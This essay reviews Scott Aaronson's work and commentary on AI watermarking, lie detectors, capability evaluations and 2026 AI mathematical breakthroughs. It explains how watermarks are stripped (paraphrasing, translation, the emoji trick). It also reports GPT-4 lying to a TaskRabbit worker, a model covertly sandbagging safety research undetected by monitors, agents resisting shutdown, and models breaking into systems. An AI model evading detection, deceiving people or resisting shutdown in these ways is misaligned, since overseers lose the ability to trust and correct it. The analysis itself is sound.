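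In general, a chosen token with probability p adds H(1/p) on average, where H(n) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, extended by a standard formula to values between the whole numbers. Averaging over the tokens the server might choose gives these figures:

| What the model faces at each step | Average per token | Expected total for 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One certain token | 1.00 | 400 |
| Two tokens, at 99% and 1% | 1.05 | 419 |
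| Two tokens, at 70% and 30% | 1.45 | 579 |
| Two equally likely tokens | 1.50 | 600 |
| Four equally likely tokens | 2.08 | 833 |

The total for 400 tokens of ordinary text has a standard deviation of 20, so a text in which two tokens were equally likely at every step scores ten standard deviations above an ordinary one. A detector that flagged every total above 500 would catch nearly all such texts and wrongly flag about two ordinary texts in a million, provided that it counted repeated phrases only once. But a text in which one token had a 99% probability at every step scores only about one standard deviation above an ordinary one, which is too little to count as evidence.

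Factual passages are therefore hard to mark. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work has reached the word "Principia", and the only correct next word is "Mathematica". Aaronson expected most computer code to leave plenty of room for a watermark, since programmers can choose variable names and write either a+b or b+a. A reader, VZ, answered that models copy the conventions of the surrounding code and that formatting tools remove the free choices about spacing. Anthropic agrees that code generally carries less of a watermark than other text.

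### Removing the watermark

Light editing weakens the signal without destroying it. Suppose the function uses each token and the four before it, so that changing one token affects up to five terms of the sum. If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, 0.9⁵ or about 59% of the terms remain unchanged. The expected excess in a 400-token text of even choices falls from 200 to about 118, which is still about six standard deviations. Replacing 25% leaves only 24% of the terms unchanged and an excess of about 47, which is too small for confident detection.

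OpenAI measured a similar decline in textGrain, the watermark it announced in October 2026. The Chinese journalist 樊 (2026) reported in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号* that the detector caught 92% of 400-token passages before editing, 66% with a tenth of the words replaced by synonyms, and 17% with a quarter replaced.

Anyone can remove the whole watermark with little effort. They can have an openly available model paraphrase the text, or get the answer in French and translate it with another tool. They can also ask the model to put an emoji between the words, then delete the emojis. The r's used to choose each word depended on the emojis before it, so the detector computes different r's once the emojis are gone.

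Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, every watermark has this weakness. Their attacker can make small random changes to a text and judge whether it is still as good as before. The attacker keeps the changes that do no harm and repeats. After enough steps, the text is close to a random pick from all the good answers, and nothing remains of the choices made with the key. Two of Aaronson's commenters, Alex Selby and DavidM, doubted the assumptions. Some good answers may differ so much that no series of small, harmless changes leads from one to another, and even if one does, following it might take impossibly long. But the simple tricks already work against the watermarks in use, so the dispute matters more for future schemes.

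Aaronson has more hope for what he calls semantic watermarking, which would place the signal in a text's concepts so that it remains after rewording. He wrote in 2026 that recent versions seem to work, though without any theoretical guarantee. According to Selby, the method Aaronson cited uses the meaning of the preceding text but marks individual tokens, so rewording would still weaken the watermark.

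### From a prototype to a legal duty

Aaronson worked out his watermarking scheme in the autumn of 2022, and the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner built and tested a prototype. A few hundred tokens of text seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. OpenAI's leaders decided not to deploy the scheme, mainly because they feared that customers would dislike the watermark and leave for a competitor without one.

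In *Openness on OpenAI* (May 2024), Aaronson still planned to spend his last months at the company moving the watermark towards deployment. He hoped that California would make every company use one, so that none would lose customers by going first, but the state's law covered only audiovisual content. Google put a very similar scheme, SynthID, into its Gemini models but tightly restricted who could use the detector, so it was little help to the professors who kept asking Aaronson how to catch cheating students. He mostly sent them to Pangram, a commercial detector that looks for habits of style common in AI writing.

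A reader complained that Pangram had attributed about half of many chapters in a children's book to AI, although the reader's wife had written it. A watermark has an advantage over a detector like Pangram because its false alarm rate follows from the mathematics of the key and does not depend on how a person writes.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form, with a transition period for older models. Aaronson had hoped California would impose such a requirement. Anthropic chose a version of SynthID for Claude and credited the family of methods to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. It applied the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it to Europe. Aaronson, who had never published a paper on the scheme, wrote "Thanks, EU!" and was gratified by the credit.

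OpenAI followed on 5 October, promising to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU "over the next few weeks", as Sharma (2026) reported in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*. Business customers who build on its models can switch the watermark on anywhere in the world. The French company Mistral went back to Aaronson's way of drawing tokens. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December, reports that its detector catches 91–95% of marked texts while wrongly flagging one ordinary text in a thousand.

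Aaronson had understood that anyone would be able to check a text for Claude's watermark. In November, Stellman (2026) pointed out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still could not. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* offered detection only as a private preview for approved bodies, including regulators, news media and educational organisations, with wider access to come. OpenAI is also opening its detector to researchers first. One reason to limit access is that anyone who can query a detector freely can keep editing a text until it passes, but teachers without access can't check for the watermark.

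Even with access, a school could not treat a positive result as proof of cheating. OpenAI's detector is designed for a false-alarm rate of 1%, at which a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 100. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at the same setting. A student who writes an essay and has Claude translate it will also hand in marked text, because Claude chose every word of the translation. The watermark will mostly catch students who copy long answers without changing them. Catching them is still worthwhile, since many students who cheat are in a hurry, but anyone running a serious propaganda campaign can paraphrase the text or use a model that has no watermark.

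### Unpublished work and the motives of his colleagues

Aaronson had a second project, on how far a model's trained behaviour carries over to new situations. When the guests discussed this question at the roundtable, he said, "I'm working on it now." Below the transcript, a reader named Karl asked why he kept bringing up this work without giving details, and whether OpenAI had forbidden him to share them. Aaronson said he was free to discuss it and had done so in lectures, but wanted a coherent enough story for a research paper first. He was used to quantum computing, where his projects took years, and AI moved much faster. He had also been slow to write up the watermark, and by the time he sat down to write the paper, other researchers had absorbed his scheme and gone further.

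Another reader, Adam Treat, argued that the leaders of AI companies used talk of doom to distract the public from more immediate problems and to justify ordinary greed. Aaronson replied that he had met a large fraction of the people in AI safety and was very confident that Treat was wrong about their motives. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owned no shares in the company at the time and was already rich.

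Treat, who said he owned part of a company building open-source models, pointed to OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4. He quoted an interview in which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that competition was a more salient reason for the secrecy than safety. Aaronson answered that people who fear powerful AI see publishing a model's details as reckless. He added that in a year, nobody had invited him to any secret meetings where his colleagues laughed at everyone who believed them. Treat replied that they would hardly invite someone who would tell. Aaronson's answer explains why a sincere person might favour secrecy, but it does not address Sutskever's statement.

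The question came up again in May 2024, when Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had recruited Aaronson and led the safety team he worked on, resigned and OpenAI split up the team. Aaronson wrote that in two years he had "never once found a smoke-filled room" where people laughed at those who took safety seriously. He admitted that he had mostly met colleagues who cared about safety, and thought it fair to ask whether good intentions can survive bad incentives. He added that, as far as he knew, he had signed no agreement against criticising the company, and that as a temporary contractor he held no shares in it.

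When commenters pressed him, he said he could not rule out such a room, but the simplest explanation was that nearly everyone at OpenAI believed in its mission and understood it in different ways. He knew most of the people who had left, and he thought their view of the leadership was closer to his own than to the cynics'. He said anyone who takes AI catastrophe seriously may reasonably hold OpenAI to "ridiculously, world-historically high standards" and criticise it for falling short, but he thought it did very well by the standards of ordinary companies.

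This is good evidence about the people he worked with, but weaker evidence about how the company makes decisions. OpenAI's leaders could sincerely believe in safety and still shelve his watermark for fear of losing customers. They announced a watermark only when European law required their competitors to have one too.

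## Warning signs: his 2023 proposal and his 2026 blog posts

OpenAI could shelve its watermark because society can live with some cheating. For the danger Yudkowsky described, Aaronson wanted something that would make companies stop even if they lost customers. At the roundtable he asked for "legible warning bells", meaning test results or events so clear that people who disagree about AI risk would all accept them as a reason to stop. He hoped to get them from interpretability research, which studies what a neural network computes internally and might catch a model lying, and from capability evaluations, in which testers check before a model's release whether it can do specified dangerous things.

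### A lie detector for language models

Aaronson took his example of interpretability from Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley. He said you can train a language model to lie by giving it many examples such as "two plus two is five". Researchers can still find a representation of the truth, or at least of what the training data treated as true, in the network's inner layers, before the output layer overrides it.

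He was probably thinking of *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns, Steinhardt and two colleagues. Their method works without anyone telling it which statements are true. The researchers feed a model a statement and its negation, record the network's internal activity for each, and search that activity for a measurement p, between 0 and 1, that behaves like a probability of truth. The search looks for the p that makes this quantity as small as possible, on average, over many pairs:

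[p(statement) − (1 − p(negation))]² + min[p(statement), p(negation)]²

The first term is small when the two values add to one, and the second is small when one of them is close to zero. The second term rules out the useless solution of answering 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the measurement was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when a misleading prompt led a model to answer wrongly.

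Aaronson had the main idea right, although Burns and his colleagues misled their models with prompts rather than training them to lie. The harder problem is that negating a statement flips other properties besides its truth, such as whether most people would agree with it. For sums and simple facts, that property coincides with truth. Researchers can score a lie detector on arithmetic because they know the answers, but they don't know the answers to questions about a model's secret plans.

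Yudkowsky predicted that a good enough detector would raise an alarm if a fairly smart AI was planning to kill people, but that a smarter AI would work out where the detector was and "route its thoughts around it". Engineers could cause this by accident if they respond to each alarm by retraining the model until the alarm stops. The resulting model may be honest, or it may lie in a way the detector misses, and the engineers could not use the detector to distinguish the two.

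### What GPT-4 could and could not do

As an example of capability evaluation, Aaronson pointed to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), then run by Paul Christiano. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, ARC tested whether the model could copy itself, deceive people or make money. In the best-known test, GPT-4 worked out how to hire someone on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was not, and that it was visually impaired. By Aaronson's account, GPT-4 could not copy itself or hack into systems.

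Members of the public were running rougher experiments with AutoGPT, a program that let GPT act on the internet by itself. Some told it to copy itself, acquire power and wreak havoc. Aaronson compared these experiments to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a germ more dangerous to study it. He said AutoGPT seemed "pretty ineffective" so far, but he expected that to change.

Success in such a test proves that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the testers may not have found the right way to draw the ability out, or the model might fail on purpose. ARC also had only early versions of GPT-4, as OpenAI acknowledged in its report on the model. OpenAI still released the model after it deceived the TaskRabbit worker in a test that became famous.

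### Deciding in advance what counts

Aaronson wanted testers to prepare their evaluations and decide which abilities would count as warning signs before a company trained or released a model. Then everyone could "legibly agree" that a model was too dangerous to release.

Yudkowsky thought the later evidence was already predictable. He mentioned toy models, small simulated systems in which a robot that plans far ahead tries to resist being shut down. Aaronson said that people would dismiss these as just toy models. "Things that are obvious to you are not obvious to most people," he told Yudkowsky. He added that even if they had been obvious to him, somebody would still have to make them obvious to the rest of the world.

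This argument is sound, and arithmetic shows why the timing matters. Suppose a sceptic gives a 1% chance that a certain model is dangerous. If a test result is a hundred times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, it should raise the sceptic's estimate to about 50%. If it is only twice as likely, the estimate should rise to about 2%. After seeing an alarming result, the sceptic can always decide that safe models produce such results too, and so lower the ratio from a hundred to two. This is much harder if the sceptic committed to a ratio before the test.

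Marcus had also suggested a threshold. People had already rigged versions of GPT-4 to express a wish to annihilate humanity. If engineers could not control even those, he said, maybe they should not build GPT-5, or at least not GPT-6. Yudkowsky objected, as he did to tests in general, that a smart enough AI would pass anyway. Marcus agreed that passing would guarantee nothing, but thought failing would still be a reason to pause. Likewise, a warning sign in Aaronson's evaluations can be worth acting on even if the absence of one means little.

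The idea seemed to have some political support in mid-2023. Marcus and Sam Altman had recently testified together before the US Senate, and Aaronson was struck by "how little daylight" there was between them. Altman accepted that companies should have to clear more powerful systems with a regulator before deploying them. Marcus was pleased too, but noted that an OpenAI lobbying document did not seem entirely consistent with Altman's testimony.

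### After the alarm

When Aaronson said a lie detector would give people a warning bell, Yudkowsky answered, "Cool. What do you do after?" He asked whether the planet had the capacity to shut down all AI research past that point. Aaronson did not know, but thought the chances would be much better if people could point to a clear experiment. Yudkowsky expected people to say they still had to build AIs that sometimes lied, because otherwise China would get ahead.

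Marcus shared this fear. Microsoft had helped galvanise him by keeping its chatbot Sydney running after it had done "some awfully strange things". He had expected the company to withdraw it for a while.

Below the transcript, a reader called Shmi wrote that the main disagreement was over whether or when people would get a "fire alarm", and regretted that the conversation turned to politics just as it reached this technical point. But the technical question can't be separated from politics, because a warning is of little use if nobody acts on it. Another reader, Andrew, thought the guests had wrongly assumed that a few large companies would go on controlling AI. If any tech-savvy teenager could build one, there might be millions of slightly different AIs, and only one would have to go rogue. Tests before release would then catch only the dangerous models whose makers chose to test them.

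Events at OpenAI have since provided evidence for both sides. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after alignment tests, and in November the company disclosed that its monitors had mostly failed to detect another model covertly doing worse work on safety research. The first event is close to what Aaronson hoped for, a company holding back a product because of a test. But it fell far short of the shutdown Yudkowsky had in mind, and by late November computer scientists were already using GPT-6.2 Astra to find new algorithms. The second event shows that a model can misbehave without being detected, whether or not it has information about how the detection works.

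In both cases OpenAI was judging its own models. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, an April 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, praised the companies for letting government institutes and other outsiders test models before release. But it argued that this was of limited use if the testers could not verify that a model was safe and the company had no obligation to listen to them. It said that relying on OpenAI's word might have been acceptable in 2023 but no longer was. The companies have made far more progress on the first part of Aaronson's proposal, a clear test, than on the second, an agreement about what would follow.

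### The signs that sceptics had asked for

Aaronson came to think that many of his colleagues would not accept any sign. He had once been hard to persuade himself. He recalled in *Remarks at UT on the Pentagon/Anthropic situation* (2026) that fifteen or twenty years earlier, Yudkowsky and others had told him that AI was the biggest issue facing the world, and that it might turn against people or the military might commandeer it first. He and others had replied that they read too much science fiction. By March 2026 the Pentagon was threatening to take over Anthropic's technology because the company would not drop certain limits on its military use. Aaronson told his audience to "forever" retire the argument that a prediction about AI sounds too much like a science-fiction plot.

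He went further on 15 September, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). He wrote that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that a superintelligence would not take over the world without warning. People would first see AI agents break out of containment and conspire to hack websites in pursuit of strange goals, and see AIs solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even one of the million-dollar Millennium Problems. The time to panic would be when those things happened.

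Aaronson thought that time had come. The week before, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Millennium Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The solution shows that a perfectly smooth flow, pushed by a smooth outside force, can break down in a finite time. The case without an outside force was still open. OpenAI spent at least about $15 million on computing, by Aaronson's figures, and built on an approach that two human mathematicians had pioneered. In July, Anthropic reported incidents in which its models got into real computer systems. These incidents come close to the description of agents that break out.

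Aaronson described his position as the sceptical one of 2006, brought up to date, and then wrote it as a scream of more than a hundred capital A's. He had no patience left for the "neverending shell game" in which people say that of course AI can do the latest dramatic thing, and ask to be woken when it does the next one. He called accepting the danger now "the epistemic bare minimum" and compared it to accepting Jesus after the Second Coming.

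The shell game is the strongest evidence yet for deciding on thresholds in advance. The sceptics had a rough list of signs, but they had never decided what should happen when the signs appeared, beyond panic, so nothing did. It would also have helped to separate signs of how an AI behaves when it has the chance, such as escaping from a test, from signs only of how capable it is, such as solving a Millennium Problem. Capability bears on how soon a superintelligence might arrive, but hardly at all on what it would want.

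In 2026 Aaronson wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation, "and you and I were *wrong* about it". This was a plainer admission than in 2023, when he credited Yudkowsky with raising the issue early. He did not adopt the forecast that everyone will die. He still saw "enormous uncertainty" about the rest of people's lives, but expected them to revolve mostly around AI and how well people direct its power towards human flourishing.

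### "Let it be by AI"

The mathematics affected him so strongly partly because he had wished for it. At the roundtable he ruled out an AI that is "existentially dangerous, but also boring", because anything able to kill everyone would have amazing abilities. If people solved alignment, he said, they could use those abilities against climate change or the risk of nuclear war. He also wanted to know why the universe is quantum-mechanical and how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. "And if it's to be by AI, then fine," he said. "Let it be by AI." He had tried for a year to get original scientific insights from GPT-4 without success, and did not know whether to feel disappointed or relieved.

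AI took a little over three years to get from there to the Riemann hypothesis. In September 2025 Aaronson reported that GPT-5 had helped him with a proof about quantum complexity classes, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The model gave a wrong answer, he explained why it was wrong, and after a few rounds it suggested something useful, as a graduate student might. It could help an expert who was stuck, though it could not yet write a whole paper.

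The following May, an OpenAI model settled a question that the mathematician Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n, and the model constructed a counterexample. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, Aaronson described the graduate students who came to his office with the news, morose about their futures. He wrote that "we're now over the top of this particular rollercoaster", and that he did not know whether to hope or dread that it would go all the way to P versus NP. In the same post he discussed Pope Leo's first encyclical, which is about AI. He agreed that people should develop AI for the common good and not for one company's profit. To him, the most notable part was the presence of Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability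 team and so does the kind of research that Aaronson had hoped would produce a lie detector.

OpenAI released 372 results at once on 6 October, a day Aaronson called *The Mathocalypse* (2026). They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She texted him that the paper read like the work of someone on psychedelics and she could not get through it without an AI's help. A month later, a startup used a Claude model to prove a conjecture Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. The conjecture implies that quantum computers have no enormous advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he wrote that he was satisfied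 to have been right, awestruck, disappointed that humans had not proved it first, and fatigued.

On 20 November, Aaronson woke to the news that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis in a generalised form. According to the hypothesis, the number of primes up to n differs by little more than √n from the number you would expect if each whole number x were prime at random with probability 1/ln(x). At dinner the night before, someone had asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he had said not to be sure of such things any more.

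The proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic soon used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Aaronson expected mathematicians to need years to understand the ideas. In 2023 he had been curious about what such a mind "could teach us", but so far it has provided answers without the explanations.

Lean, a fairly simple program, lets mathematicians trust a proof that nobody understands, but alignment researchers have no program that can check whether an AI cares about people. Even Lean can fail. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson warned that its remaining bugs needed urgent repair because "a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit them" to prove something false, though he saw no sign that this had happened. Yudkowsky had raised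 the same worry about the lie detector, which is a much worse tool than Lean.

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which theorists had regarded since the 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. The problem compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both have many more terms for larger tables, but the determinant can be computed with only polynomially many additions and multiplications. The new proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut. In Anthropic's proof, the number of steps for an n × n table must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c, which eventually exceeds every polynomial. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson toasted the result and prayed that "at the bottom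 of this terrifying rollercoaster" would be a world he and his children would be glad to live in.

His 2023 wish has come true, which both delights and frightens him. He does not seem to mind much that AI may take over his profession. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, he says that most people already find meaning in family, community and art, and that he and the few others whose work is needed for discovery should maybe "just get over" themselves. He would accept such a future "in a heartbeat", given the realistic alternatives.

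In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (25 November 2026), he wrote that the past week was very much how he had always imagined the beginning of an AI singularity. He hoped people would get lucky and it would "merely" be a singularity for hard mathematical problems. The alternatives frighten him. He also wrote that some of the new algorithms would break encryption now in use, and that he was virtually certain the AI companies already had one or more such discoveries they had not published.
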